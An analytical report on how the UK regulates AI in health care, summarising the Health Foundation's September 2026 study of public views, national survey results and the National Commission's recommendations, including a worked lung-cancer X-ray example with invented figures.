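# What the UK public wants from the regulation of AI in health care: the Health Foundation's September 2026 report and the National Commission's recommendations

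## How the UK regulates AI in health care and where the report came from

The National Health Service (NHS) already uses artificial intelligence (AI) in everyday care. Every stroke unit in England has AI software that analyses brain scans, and half of hospital trusts are deploying tools that help to diagnose conditions such as lung cancer. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, gave these figures in its September 2025 press release *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*. NHS staff are also trying out ambient voice technology, software that listens to a consultation and drafts notes or letters.

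Two documents on how the UK should regulate AI in health care appeared on 10 September 2026. The Health Foundation, an independent UK health charity, published *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026), which reports what the public wants from the rules. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), an advisory body that the MHRA had set up a year earlier, published 44 recommendations for a new regulatory framework. The government accepted all 44 less than a month later.

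### When software counts as a medical device

UK law treats AI as one kind of software, and some software as a medical device. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 define a medical device as an instrument, apparatus, appliance, software, material or other article that meets two conditions. Its manufacturer must intend people to use it on human beings for at least one of these purposes:

- diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, treating or alleviating disease
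- diagnosing, monitoring, treating, alleviating or compensating for an injury or handicap
- investigating, replacing or modifying the anatomy or a physiological process
- controlling conception

The product must also not achieve its main effect by pharmacological, immunological or metabolic means, which distinguishes a device from a medicine. Software easily meets that condition, so whether AI counts as a medical device depends almost entirely on what the manufacturer intends it to do. Under the regulations, the labelling, instructions for use and promotional materials establish that intention. AI software that meets the definition is called "AI as a medical device".

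Because the definition of a medical device depends on the maker's claims, it can be unclear whether a product counts as one. The MHRA explored this problem at a workshop in February 2026, part of its AI Airlock programme, in which the agency and companies test how device rules apply to real AI products. One product discussed was Nu, an AI health coach that the digital health company Numan currently offers as a wellness tool, which keeps it outside device law. Numan planned to have Nu explain customers' blood test results. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, delegates thought that interpreting an individual's medical data in this way might bring Nu up to the legal boundary.

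Context can also affect whether advice counts as medical. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is lifestyle advice for most people, but the delegates felt it could be medical advice for a patient on obesity medication. They also thought a disclaimer such as "not a substitute for a doctor's advice" should not exempt a product from regulation if the product behaves like a device. These are opinions from a workshop, and the MHRA has not adopted them as policy.

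A product that does not count as a medical device may still fall under data protection or consumer law, but its maker has no duty under the device regulations to monitor its safety once people are using it.

### What the MHRA does, and how risk sets the scrutiny

The MHRA, an executive agency of the Department of Health and Social Care, enforces device law on behalf of the Health Secretary. Manufacturers must register every device on the market in Great Britain with the agency. Its Software Group answers manufacturers' questions, reviews technical files and carries out post-market surveillance, collecting and reviewing information on devices' safety and performance after they go on sale. Patients and professionals can report problems through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, as the agency explains in *Software and artificial intelligence (AI) as a medical device*.

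The MHRA does not itself examine most devices before they go on sale. Who examines a device depends on its risk class, which can be I, IIa, IIb or III, from lowest risk to highest. The classification rules start from the product's stated intended purpose, which also determines whether it counts as a device.

The manufacturer of a Class I device usually assesses for itself whether the device complies with the regulations. Under the government's guidance, *Medical devices conformity assessment and the CE mark*, a manufacturer who is satisfied that it does writes a statement declaring this, and can then put the UKCA mark on the device and place it on the market. An outside assessor is needed only if the device is sterile or has a measuring function, and assesses only those aspects of the manufacturing. For devices in Class IIa and above, the manufacturer must apply to an approved body, an organisation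 that assesses devices against the regulations and certifies them.

This makes the line between Class I and Class IIa important for AI. TORTUS, an ambient voice tool built on a large language model (the kind of AI that produces text), is on the market as a Class I device on its maker's own declaration. According to the MHRA workshop report, it would probably need a higher class if its functions moved from documenting a consultation to supporting a diagnosis or a clinical decision. That point is hard to define. Transcribing everything is plainly documentation, but a tool that picks out what is clinically relevant and arranges it into a letter already influences what the next doctor reads.

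The classification rules have also historically focused on physical harm, whereas a text generator causes harm indirectly. Delegates at the workshop said an error in summarising a patient's allergies could be far more serious than other errors in the same summary. They added that an error rate that looks low before launch can still affect many patients once the whole health service uses the tool.

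### Why Northern Ireland is different

The system described so far covers England, Scotland and Wales. Northern Ireland follows the EU's medical device regulations because of the Northern Ireland Protocol, part of the terms on which the UK left the EU. The Protocol, which the Windsor Framework amended in 2023, keeps many EU rules on goods in force there so that goods can cross the land border with Ireland without checks. Northern Ireland therefore also has its own UK legislation, the Medical Devices (Northern Ireland Protocol) Regulations 2021. When ministers wanted to change the fees that pay for the MHRA's surveillance work, they had to amend both sets of UK regulations (debate of 21 January 2026, Parallel Parliament, 2026).

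A reform of Great Britain's rules therefore does not automatically apply in Northern Ireland, although the two sets of rules may become more similar. In 2026 the MHRA published draft regulations on what manufacturers must do before sale. *UK Medical Devices Reform*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes them as closely aligned with the EU's.

### Why rules for fixed products fit AI poorly

Medical device law developed around products that stay the same. A manufacturer states what the product is for, somebody assesses it against that purpose, and every unit sold afterwards matches the one that passed. The manufacturer makes any design changes deliberately and at a known time.

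AI software can keep changing because its manufacturer may update the underlying model often, retrain it on new data or add functions. The manufacturer can handle small updates through its ordinary quality procedures. A larger change, such as a new diagnostic claim or greater autonomy, may amount to a new intended purpose. The MHRA workshop report warns that this can mean reclassification, a fresh assessment and further duties after sale. The manufacturer has to decide which kind of change each update makes, even if it updates the model every few weeks.

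AI also behaves differently from place to place, even when nobody has changed it. The MHRA said it set up the Commission partly because more factors affect an AI system's performance, over time and in different patient groups, than affect a pill or a piece of hardware. A scan-reading tool that did well on one hospital's patients may do worse on another's, and its results depend partly on how staff use it and on the quality of the data they give it. Large language models can also produce different outputs from the same input. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge who led the Commission's technology working group, concluded in the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) that regulators cannot rely on approving a system once.

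The 2002 regulations have long included duties that apply after a device is sold, and the government strengthened them in 2025, according to its guidance *Implementation of the future regulations*. In October 2022 the MHRA published a roadmap for reforming the regulation of software and AI. It has also agreed principles with its American and Canadian counterparts for "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer sets out in advance how it will alter a model and check the result.

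The remaining weakness seems to be mostly that incident reporting depends on somebody noticing a problem. Delegates at the Airlock workshop doubted that lay users could recognise when an AI product had drifted outside its validated purpose, and they looked to clinicians and the organised health system to act as "smoke detectors".

### The Commission

The MHRA launched the Commission on 26 September 2025 to advise it on a new framework. The chair is Alastair Denniston, a consultant eye doctor and professor of regulatory science at the University of Birmingham. The deputy chair is Henrietta Hughes, a GP and the Patient Safety Commissioner for England. The other members listed on the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* page include Lawrence, the epidemiologist Cathie Sudlow, the lawyer Richard Susskind, the head of an American coalition on health AI and a senior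 doctor from a large hospital group in Connecticut. The launch announcement promised experts from companies "like Google and Microsoft", but no core member is listed as affiliated with either company. Specialist working groups supported the core members.

The Commission is "non-statutory", meaning that no Act of Parliament created it and it has no legal powers. It could recommend changes, but the MHRA and ministers were free to ignore them. The government also describes it as independent, which is a fair description of its judgement, but the MHRA hosted it, provided its secretariat and oversaw its research programme. The Commission's *Summary minutes* of its first meeting, on 15 October 2025, list a non-executive director of the MHRA among those present. Commissioners were unpaid.

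Its remit went beyond device law to accountability, transparency, clinical practice and how health organisations govern their use of AI. Its mission included helping to make the NHS the most AI-enabled health system in the world and attracting investment to the UK.

The Commission's summary of its aim was regulation that is "safe, fast and trusted". Denniston, in *The future regulation of AI in healthcare*, explained the three words in November 2025:

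- **Safe** does not mean free of risk. People accept proportionate risks every day, and failing to innovate can endanger patients as much as failing to regulate.
- **Fast** is a matter of patients' interests as well as companies'. Delay withholds benefits from patients, and it can finish off the small firms that make many of these tools.
- **Trusted** requires an open process, including public reporting of safety problems that arise in routine care, and a regulator able to keep up with the technology.

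Denniston offered these aims as "compass points rather than a map" a month before the Commission opened its call for evidence and about four months before the Health Foundation's workshops began. The Commission therefore made speed one of its aims before it had gathered the public's views on how much speed matters. The workshop participants later ranked speed below safety.

### The Health Foundation's part

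The Health Foundation was the Commission's research partner from the start. It reviewed existing evidence, contributed survey findings and ran the public deliberation. Its chief executive, Jennifer Dixon, was also a commissioner. The September report is therefore best read as evidence gathered for the Commission rather than as an independent check on it, though these ties are not a reason to doubt the findings.

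The main publications came out in this order:

| Date | Publication |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2026 | The Health Foundation's analysis of its survey on technology and AI in health care |
| 11 June 2026 | Two evidence reports for the Commission: one on its research and engagement, one on the responses to its call for evidence |
| 10 September 2026 | The Health Foundation's report on the public's views, and the Commission's 44 recommendations |
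| 6 October 2026 | The government's response |

The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) accepts all 44 recommendations and gives first steps for each. The Health Foundation's report and the Commission's recommendations were published on the same date in September, but the Commission could draw on the charity's findings when writing its recommendations because it had received an advance copy under embargo by June.

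Thornton and colleagues combine the Health Foundation's regular polling on attitudes to AI with a deliberative exercise, in which members of the public learn about a question, discuss it at length and then give considered views. The research company Ipsos ran the exercise online and in person in March and April 2026, with 78 people in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff (Ipsos, *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*). The Health Foundation calls the exercise UK-wide, though none of the three places is in Scotland or Northern Ireland.

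A survey of a large sample can estimate how common a view currently is in the population, though respondents have often barely considered the subject. A deliberative exercise gives a small group information and time to argue, and can show what its members come to want and why, but it cannot show how many people in the country would agree with them.

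## What national surveys found

Between July 2025 and March 2026, three survey companies questioned large samples of the UK public about AI in health care. Censuswide ran a survey for the Health Foundation, which the charity has repeated every year since 2023. Ipsos surveyed members of its KnowledgePanel, also for the Health Foundation, using questions that the MHRA and the Commission's leaders helped to develop. Focaldata ran a survey with King's College London, independently of the Commission.

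| | Censuswide | KnowledgePanel | Focaldata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 30 July to 1 October 2025 | 4 to 10 December 2025 | 24 to 30 March 2026 |
| Members of the public | 8,000, aged 16 and over | 2,214, aged 16 and over | 2,093, aged 18 and over |
| NHS staff | Separate sample of 2,027 | No separate sample | 193 within the public sample |
| Type of panel | Opt-in | Probability | Opt-in |

### How the companies found their respondents

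Censuswide draws its samples from an opt-in panel, which people usually join in return for small rewards. It selects each sample to resemble the population on chosen characteristics. According to the Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026), the 2025 sample matched the 2021 census on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic group. But matching cannot correct for unmeasured traits. People who volunteer for online surveys are probably more at ease with technology than other people, which could bias the results of a survey about AI.

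The charity tried to reduce this bias with telephone interviews of 240 adults at risk of digital exclusion. Each met at least two of three criteria: being 65 or older, having a household income under £25,000, and having no qualifications gained after the age of 18. They make up only 3% of the sample, so they can change the overall results only slightly.

KnowledgePanel is a probability panel that now has more than 25,000 members. Ipsos selects addresses at random and invites the people who live there; nobody can volunteer to join. The Health Foundation's *We need to talk* (2026), which reports a later survey of the same panel, explains that Ipsos gives tablets to people who are not online. Random selection makes a margin of error meaningful. For 2,214 people, it is about two percentage points either way, and somewhat more after weighting.

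A probability panel can still be unrepresentative if the people who refuse differ from those who agree. The technical note in Ipsos' *Half of the public avoided seeking help from their GP* gives a response rate of 51% for the December survey, which presumably leaves out households that declined to join the panel. To compensate, Ipsos weighted the answers by factors including education, ethnicity and local deprivation.

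KnowledgePanel should give the more reliable estimate of how many people hold a view, even though its sample is smaller. Censuswide's survey is more useful for comparing small groups and tracking change, because it is nearly four times the size and any bias in its panel should stay roughly constant from year to year. The Health Foundation reports only statistically significant differences. These are unlikely to be due to chance, but significance tests can't show whether panel members think like the wider public.

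Focaldata also recruited through online panels that people choose to join. The introduction to King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) lists the weighting variables as age, gender, region and vote at the 2024 general election, but the technical page lists education instead of the vote. The difference in weighting probably has little effect on the large majorities, but it could matter for the close results.

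The KnowledgePanel findings are the hardest to use because the UK government's June 2026 report on the Commission's research describes them almost entirely in words. The report shows which uses and safeguards people prefer, but not by how much.

### Awareness and support

In the KnowledgePanel survey, more than a quarter of people said they did not know where the NHS uses AI, while others mentioned appointment scheduling, the reading of scans and chatbots. Graduates knew more than people with less education. In the Censuswide survey, 55% of the public said in 2025 that they knew at least something about how the NHS uses technology, up from 50% in 2023.

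People can know little about AI in the NHS and still overestimate how common it is. Focaldata asked half its sample to guess what share of GPs use AI in clinical decisions, and the median guess was 39%. A 2025 survey of GPs by the Nuffield Trust and the Royal College of General Practitioners found that 8% did. The other half guessed that 43% of GPs use AI for any part of their clinical work, including notes and administration, compared with 28% in the GP survey. Respondents seem to have barely distinguished between the two kinds of use.

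Respondents do distinguish between them when saying what they support. The table gives the Censuswide results for 2024 and 2025. The 2024 wave, which the Health Foundation commissioned that June and July, covered 7,201 members of the public and 1,292 NHS staff.

| | Public 2024 | Public 2025 | NHS staff 2024 | NHS staff 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support AI for administration | 61% | 66% | 81% | 86% |
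| Support AI for patient care | 54% | 54% | 76% | 80% |
| Think AI will improve quality of care | 33% | 38% | 49% | 57% |
| Think AI will make quality of care worse | 18% | 19% | 11% | 10% |

Administration here means tasks such as sending letters and planning staff rotas, and patient care means tasks such as diagnosing illness and recommending treatment. The public became a little more hopeful about AI over the year, but its support grew only for administrative uses and did not change for patient care. The 2024 figures for staff, which the Clinical Services Journal's *Majority of NHS staff support using AI in patient care* reported at the time, were already far above the public's, and staff support then rose for both kinds of use.

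By contrast, opinion of the technology already in the NHS worsened. The share of the public who think technology in general makes care worse rose from 8% to 13%, and among staff it rose from 6% to 19%, although majorities of both groups still think it makes care better. The Health Foundation points out that the technology question was about the present ("makes") and the AI question was about the future ("will make"). People can be unhappy with current systems and still expect AI to help.

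Staff and the public differ most on whether AI is safe and accurate enough. Among staff, 61% agreed that AI is safe to use for patient care and 13% disagreed, compared with 32% and 23% of the public. Half of staff thought AI systems were more accurate than a doctor at diagnosing illness, compared with 24% of the public. Many members of the public also seem to have no settled view, as 45% either neither agreed nor disagreed that AI is safe to use for patient care or did not know.

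The Focaldata survey found much less support for clinical AI than Censuswide had found about six months earlier. Only 37% of respondents were in favour of the NHS using AI to help professionals with clinical decisions such as diagnosing illness, understanding test results or deciding on treatments, while 38% were against. Strong opponents (15%) outnumbered strong supporters (8%). Censuswide had found 54% in favour and 33% against for a very similar use.

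Part of the difference comes from the answer options. Focaldata let people say that they neither supported nor opposed the idea, and 23% did. In the Censuswide survey, only 13% of answers expressed neither support nor opposition. But a neutral option should reduce both support and opposition, and opposition was higher in Focaldata's survey. Among people who took a side, about 62% were in favour in the Censuswide survey and about 49% in Focaldata's. Differences in sampling, timing or wording may explain the rest, but the two surveys are not enough to determine which matters most. It would be unwise to rely on either figure alone, or to claim that a clear majority of the public backs clinical AI.

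The two surveys are closer on what people expect from AI. In King's College London's survey, 42% thought AI would improve the quality of care for people like them over the next ten years and 25% thought it would make it worse, similar to Censuswide's 38% and 19%. People were more pessimistic about other effects, with 49% expecting AI to damage patients' relationships with those who treat them and 40% expecting it to make health records less secure. Focaldata also asked people to choose the feeling that best described their reaction to AI in clinical tasks. Anxiety about safety and accuracy came first at 39%, followed by concern that health care would feel less human at 24%. Only 28% chose one of the two positive feelings, reassurance or excitement.

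### Whether a person must check the result

Censuswide ran an experiment to test how human oversight affects support for AI. It described six uses of AI to everyone in the sample. It told a randomly chosen half that health care staff would check the decisions and the other half that nobody was intended to check them, so a difference between the halves should come from the checking. When staff would check the decision, 50% were content to have AI select their medicine or treatment and 35% were not. Support was much lower without the check, and the gaps were largest for diagnosis and treatment. The gaps were slightly smaller than in 2024.

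The KnowledgePanel survey found the same pattern, which is good evidence that the pattern doesn't just reflect the kind of person who joins an opt-in panel. Removing human oversight made every use less acceptable, especially the higher-risk clinical uses. Administrative tasks were the most acceptable use, while triage and prioritisation, in which AI helps decide who needs care first, were consistently the least acceptable.

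Many respondents to the KnowledgePanel survey also said AI must be at least as safe as the best health professionals. A consistent minority said it would never be safe enough, so better test results alone may not persuade them.

Focaldata found more mixed support for human review. It asked people when they would be comfortable with AI making decisions about their care without a professional reviewing those decisions, and let them choose several circumstances. While 36% said never, 27% would be comfortable with this for minor or non-urgent conditions. The share was 23% if AI had proved as accurate as professionals, and also 23% if it had proved more accurate. Only 16% would be comfortable with it to cut waiting times significantly.

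People were much less willing to accept an AI's decision when Focaldata described a disagreement between AI and a doctor. If an NHS-approved system contradicted their own doctor's diagnosis, 55% would want a second doctor to review the case, 26% would leave the decision with their doctor, and 7% would follow the AI based on evidence that it was more accurate than doctors in that type of case. The 23% who would accept unreviewed decisions from a more accurate system were presumably not considering cases where a doctor disagreed.

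Trust in doctors also depends on how the doctor is described. In another split-sample question, 58% trusted a doctor more than AI to predict which patients are most at risk of a stroke. When Focaldata described the doctor as at the end of a long and busy shift, the figure was 45%. Most surveys compare AI with an unspecified doctor, whom respondents may well imagine as rested and unhurried, so the results could be different for doctors in an overstretched hospital.

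### Safety against speed

Both opt-in surveys made people choose between safeguards and other benefits. Censuswide offered five pairs of statements and asked which of the two was more important when using AI in health care:

| Statement | Chose it | Alternative | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a lot of evidence that AI tools work | 72% | AI tools are available quickly | 28% |
| Strict rules and regulations are in place | 71% | Companies are encouraged to develop AI in the UK | 29% |
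| A human checks an AI tool's outputs | 70% | People receive test results as quickly as possible | 30% |
| AI tools are as accurate as possible | 50% | It is possible to explain why tools produced their results | 50% |
| People always get health advice from a person | 55% | People can get health advice as quickly as possible | 45% |

Focaldata asked one question of this kind. Three-quarters (76%) said that AI tools for patient care should have official approval and regulation even if this slowed their adoption. Another 17% said doctors should be free to choose tools without official approval so that the NHS could adopt them quickly, and 7% did not know.

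Forced-choice questions are useful because nearly everyone wants health care to be both safe and fast, and asking about each separately would produce large majorities for both. Making people give one up shows which they would protect first, and the evidence is strong that they would protect safety. Different organisations, asking differently worded questions, found majorities of at least 70% for evidence, rules and human checks. When KnowledgePanel respondents considered aims for regulation, they also prioritised patient safety, accountability and explainability over innovation, speed and economic benefit. Participants in the 2026 workshops put accuracy and oversight ahead of speed.

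But these questions did not measure how much delay people would accept. Someone who would wait an extra month for better evidence would give the same answer as someone who would wait ten years. The questions did not measure strength of feeling either. The figures in each Censuswide pair add up to 100%, with no undecided group, although more than two in five of the public gave no definite opinion on other questions in the same survey. Some of the 72% who chose evidence over availability may have had almost no preference. The even split between accuracy and explainability could mean that the public is firmly divided or that most people don't mind.

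The surveys may also have asked people to choose between things that are compatible. A country can have strict rules and still encourage companies to develop AI, and predictable rules might help those companies. The Health Foundation acknowledges that the trade-offs "are not clear cut" and that regulation may be able to balance speed and safety. Focaldata's alternative to slower adoption was no official approval at all, so the 76% who rejected it include people who would be content with quick, light approval as well as people who want years of trials. Neither polling company offered an option in between, such as allowing limited, supervised use of a tool while evidence on it is gathered.

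The wording also makes speed look like a convenience, because none of the statements includes the possibility that waiting could harm patients. Denniston argued for speed on the grounds that delay keeps useful treatment from them. More people might have chosen availability if the question had described a patient whose cancer a new tool would have caught earlier, and more might have chosen evidence if it had described a patient misdiagnosed by a faulty tool.

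Only 30% of people put quick test results ahead of a human check, but 45% put quick health advice ahead of always getting that advice from a person. This suggests that people are more willing to give up human contact than human checking to get an answer sooner.

Saving money appealed to people even less than speed did. King's College London found that 74% thought it was more important for AI to improve the quality of care than to save the NHS money, while 13% thought the reverse. A smaller majority, 54%, put freeing up clinicians' time ahead of saving money, while 24% put saving money first. Ministers who want public support for AI would do better to emphasise quality of care than efficiency.

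### Consent, data and blame

Most people want a say over whether AI is used in their care. Focaldata described four tools: one that reads test results and suggests diagnoses, one that listens to an appointment and writes it up, one that reviews X-rays, and one that decides a patient's place in the queue for treatment. For each, between 58% and 63% said the NHS should tell patients in advance and let them opt out. A further 16% to 18% wanted notice without an opt-out, so at least three-quarters wanted to know beforehand. Fewer than one in five would leave the matter to the NHS.

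The answers varied surprisingly little between the four tools. On other questions people distinguished sharply between administrative and clinical uses, but about as many wanted to be able to opt out of the note-taking tool (59%) as the tool that decides who is treated first (58%). Perhaps people object to a machine listening to a private conversation as much as to one making a decision, or perhaps an opt-out is easy to say yes to. The question did not mention possible drawbacks of opting out, such as a longer wait or a clinician with less time.

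When the data would not identify them, 40% of people were comfortable with the use of their NHS records to train AI tools that could benefit future patients, and 36% were uncomfortable. When the data could identify them, the share who were comfortable fell to 33% and the share who were uncomfortable rose to 47%.

Focaldata also asked whom people would hold most responsible if AI helped a professional to examine a scan or X-ray and a problem went unnoticed. The largest share, 34%, chose the professional, while 24% chose the trust or hospital that introduced the tool, 10% the regulators who approved it and 6% the company that developed it. Another 20% said that no single party was responsible. People who want a clinician to check the AI's work may blame the clinician when the check fails. The results do not show whether they would think that fair if they knew how little the clinician could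 find out about how the tool works.

### Chatbots in place of the NHS

The public wants strict rules on AI in the NHS, but many people already take health advice from chatbots that no health professional oversees. In Focaldata's March 2026 survey, 72% of respondents had used an AI chatbot, and about two in five had used one for health. A quarter of all adults had sought health advice from a chatbot in addition to contacting a GP or another NHS service, and 15% had done so instead. One in ten had used a chatbot for mental health support instead of seeing a trained professional.

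These figures count anyone who has ever done so. The Academy of Medical Sciences' *can you spot health misinformation* reports that 16% of people aged 16 and over regularly use AI tools for health information.

Convenience (46%) and curiosity (45%) were the most common reasons for using a chatbot, and 39% had not been sure their problem was serious enough for a GP. A quarter said they had been waiting too long for NHS services. Among users, 59% thought chatbots had been good for their physical health and 53% for their mental health. The public as a whole was more doubtful, with 42% saying that chatbot advice is bad for people's mental health and 31% that it is good.

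The most worrying result is that 21% of people who had used AI for health advice, or about 9% of all adults, had at some point decided against seeking professional help because of something a chatbot told them. Some of these decisions will have been right, since many ailments don't need a doctor, but a survey cannot show which ones were dangerous. Of the same users, 76% said a chatbot had encouraged them to seek professional advice.

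These findings do not necessarily mean that the public is inconsistent. The people who ask a chatbot instead of a GP may be largely the same people who ranked speed above safeguards. People can use chatbots without trusting them, particularly when the alternative is a long wait. The KnowledgePanel survey also found that people trust consumer chatbots for health advice much less than traditional sources, even though use is already widespread, especially among the young.

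Trust rose significantly when the NHS or a health professional provided the AI. But when Censuswide asked people in England about twelve possible new functions for the NHS App, AI-generated advice for non-urgent care was the least popular. In that survey, 49% would be happy to use it and 32% would not, compared with 76% who would be happy to book hospital appointments through the App.

People may also expect more of a tool that carries the NHS name. Regulators have more control over a tool in the NHS App than over a general chatbot, which usually falls outside medical device law. Strict rules for NHS tools might therefore not affect the AI health advice that much of the public already uses.

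### Differences by sex, age and income

Women were more cautious than men on almost every question. In Focaldata's survey, 46% of women and 30% of men opposed AI in clinical decisions, and 65% of women and 45% of men would feel uncomfortable if a GP used a chatbot during a consultation. The consultation figures exclude the 8% of people who said this had already happened to them, most of whom had felt comfortable. Men were also much more willing to let the NHS use their records to train AI. The gap was smaller on a broader question in the Censuswide survey, where 51% of women and 59% of men thought technology makes care better.

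Men and women held similar views on regulation itself, however. Among women, 79% supported official approval even if it slowed adoption, as did 72% of men. Men were nearly twice as likely as women to favour letting doctors choose tools without approval, but only 22% of them did. NHS workers who took that view were also a minority, at 27% in Focaldata's survey, though this figure is rough because the sample included only 193 NHS workers.

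In Focaldata's survey, respondents aged 18 to 24 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to have used a chatbot (88% compared with 46%), but also more likely to oppose AI in clinical decisions (49% compared with 36%). Censuswide also found people aged 16 to 24 less positive than other age groups about technology in health care.

Young adults were nevertheless the least likely to say that a professional must always review AI's decisions about their care (21%, compared with 47% of those aged 65 and over). They may object to AI in medicine for reasons that human review does not address. They were also the age group most likely to say that using chatbots had harmed their mental health (25%), so experience may have put some of them off. Focaldata's sample included 222 people aged 18 to 24, too few to establish the reasons for their views. The Health Foundation has said it will study why young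 people, women and those on low incomes hold more negative views.

Only the Censuswide survey gives detailed results by social and economic position. It uses a scale based on the occupation of a household's main earner, running from A (higher managers and professionals) to E (casual workers and people who depend on state benefits). Group E was the only group in which more people thought AI would worsen the quality of care (28%) than improve it (22%). In group A, 68% thought technology in general makes care better, compared with 40% in group E.

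This gap may be growing. Groups A and B accounted for most of the rise in optimism about AI between 2024 and 2025, while opinion in the other groups hardly changed. The national average can therefore rise even when poorer households are no more convinced than before. If opt-in panels do attract people who are comfortable with technology, doubt in group E could be even higher than the surveys found.

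## What the deliberative workshops concluded

The Health Foundation's surveys had already found that most people, when made to choose, put evidence, rules and human checks ahead of speed. The workshops gave a much smaller group time to learn about the subject and debate it. Participants ranked these priorities similarly, but also said what standard an AI tool should meet and on what terms they would accept lighter rules.

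### How the workshops ran

The exercise consisted of three workshops, some online and some in person. Ipsos reports that the 78 participants broadly reflected the UK population. An official count in June 2026 put the number at 75, and the difference may come from people who missed a session.

Participants heard from experts, looked at real uses of AI in health care and considered different ways of regulating them. They then discussed what it would take for the public to trust the rules. Four questions guided the discussions:

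- What should the main aims of AI regulation in health care be?
- How should regulators rank outcomes such as accuracy, speed and equity when these conflict?
- What makes a way of regulating AI feel trustworthy?
- What conditions and safeguards would give the public confidence in the use of AI in health care?

None of these questions was about whether the NHS should use AI at all. Thornton and colleagues conclude that participants largely support its use, provided strong safeguards are in place. That is probably a fair account of the discussions, but a group asked to name the conditions for using AI is likely to express conditional support. In the foreword to its recommendations, published by the MHRA, the Commission's leaders write that the debate they heard was about how to use AI in health care, not whether to use it. The workshops are weak evidence for that claim because the organisers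 asked participants how AI should be used. The minority in the KnowledgePanel survey who said AI would never be safe enough came closer to addressing whether it should be used.

The main product of the workshops was a set of five principles that participants believed should underpin regulation. The MHRA named four of them in its September press release:

- Accuracy matters more to the public than anything else.
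- People must oversee AI wherever the health service uses it.
- The rules should be stricter for tools that could do more harm.
- No group of patients should get worse care because of AI.

The press release omits the fifth principle. The one major demand in Ipsos's key findings that these four do not cover is that monitoring should continue after a tool goes into use, with clear accountability and a regulator able to step in. Ipsos does not say whether this is the fifth principle.

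The example below shows what the principles would require of a tool that looks for lung cancer on chest X-rays, the kind of diagnostic AI that participants considered high-risk. Its figures are invented.

### The accuracy standard

Ipsos reported that participants generally wanted an AI tool to match or beat "the relevant clinician, given enough time in a real-world setting".

The phrase "given enough time" is ambiguous. It most naturally describes the clinician, so the tool would have to match a doctor who is not in a hurry. But it could also describe the tool, which would then have to reach the doctor's level after a period of real use. The first reading seems more likely, because Ipsos introduces the standard as a high bar, and letting a tool improve while patients depend on it would be a fairly low one. The difference matters for proposals such as staged authorisation, which would test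 new models in supervised use.

If the first reading is right, the tool has to match a doctor whom many patients never get. In a hospital with too few radiologists, the specialists who interpret scans, those on staff may be working through a backlog at the end of long shifts. An AI tool might do better than them in those conditions but worse than a rested radiologist, so it would fail the participants' standard even though the hospital's patients would be better off with it.

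There is still a good argument for the strict version. If regulators compared AI with overworked staff, the standard would fall whenever the service got worse, and a mediocre tool would be easiest to justify in a badly run hospital.

The standard also varies with the clinician chosen for comparison. A tool that reports on X-rays would most obviously be compared with a radiologist. But if a GP used the same software to decide whom to refer, its maker might argue that the relevant clinician was the GP, who has much less training in reading images. The standard therefore depends on the tool's stated purpose, which the manufacturer writes.

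The standard also needs a measure of performance. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 chest X-rays, 100 show a cancer. An unhurried radiologist finds 80 of the cancers and wrongly flags 500 healthy people. The tool finds 85 and wrongly flags 900. Using the tool would therefore catch five more cancers but send 400 more healthy people for further scans, adding worry and cost. Whether the tool is as good as the radiologist depends on how much a missed cancer matters compared with a false alarm. A regulator applying the participants' standard would have to decide this for each kind of tool.

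The reference to a real-world setting is easier to interpret. A manufacturer would need evidence from ordinary hospitals, where some machines are older and some patients cannot hold still, and could not rely only on a curated collection of stored images. This is demanding but reasonable, because a tool's results can vary between hospitals.

### Why speed came second

Participants valued speed, mainly because it could reduce waiting times. Ipsos describes speed as a secondary benefit, "unlocked only after accuracy and oversight are assured".

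This is a stronger position than saying that speed matters less than accuracy. Suppose the X-ray tool would cut the wait for a result from eight weeks to one, but would find 78 of 100 cancers where the radiologist finds 80. Someone weighing speed against accuracy might well accept the tool, since seven weeks is a long time to leave a cancer untreated and most patients would gain. Under the participants' ordering, the tool would be rejected because it is less accurate than the radiologist, and speed would matter only when choosing between tools that had passed on accuracy.

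The survey questions left out the harm that delay can do, and the workshops partly fill that gap. Participants connected speed with waiting lists but still put speed second.

One objection to the ordering is that delay can also harm patients. A patient with cancer whose scan goes unread for eight weeks may be harmed as badly as one whose cancer the tool misses, and Denniston had made a similar case for speed before the workshops began. Participants could reply that the NHS can shorten waits in other ways, such as by hiring radiologists, whereas only testing can show whether a tool is accurate, though this reply is weaker where there are no radiologists to hire.

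The participants' ranking, like the survey results, does not show how long people would wait for better proof of accuracy, which is mostly what regulators have to decide.

### Human oversight and lighter rules for low-risk tools

Participants generally saw AI as a tool to support clinicians, not replace them. They considered human oversight especially important for higher-risk uses such as diagnosis.

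Accuracy and oversight are separate requirements, so an X-ray tool as good as an unhurried radiologist would still need a person overseeing it. Oversight helps even then because two equally good readers tend to make different mistakes, and each can catch some of the other's. The benefit depends on the radiologist forming an independent view. If the radiologist sees the software's answer first and usually agrees with it, the second reading adds little.

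Oversight takes time, so if a radiologist reads every X-ray as carefully as before, an AI tool may find more cancers but will not shorten the queue. It could still help by putting the most suspicious images first. However, this determines who waits longer, and respondents to the KnowledgePanel survey were warier of AI in triage than of any other use.

Participants accepted lighter requirements and simpler routes to approval for lower-risk uses, such as administrative tasks, as long as robust oversight remained in place for all uses. This suggests that they were willing to let manufacturers prove less before approval if tools were still supervised afterwards.

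Robust oversight is harder to define for an administrative tool. Participants thought AI had particular potential to reduce administrative burdens, but much of that benefit disappears if staff have to check every appointment letter AI drafts. A hospital could instead check a sample and make it easy for patients to report mistakes. Participants might regard that as robust for a clinic reminder, but perhaps not for a letter telling a patient to stop taking a medicine.

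To apply the principle, somebody must also decide which tools are low-risk, and under current law the manufacturer often makes that decision first. Many kinds of software are called administrative, but a tool that books appointments stops being purely administrative once it also ranks patients by urgency. A purely administrative product is usually not a medical device, so the device regulations don't cover it, and the participants' lighter regime would be stricter for such products than the present one.

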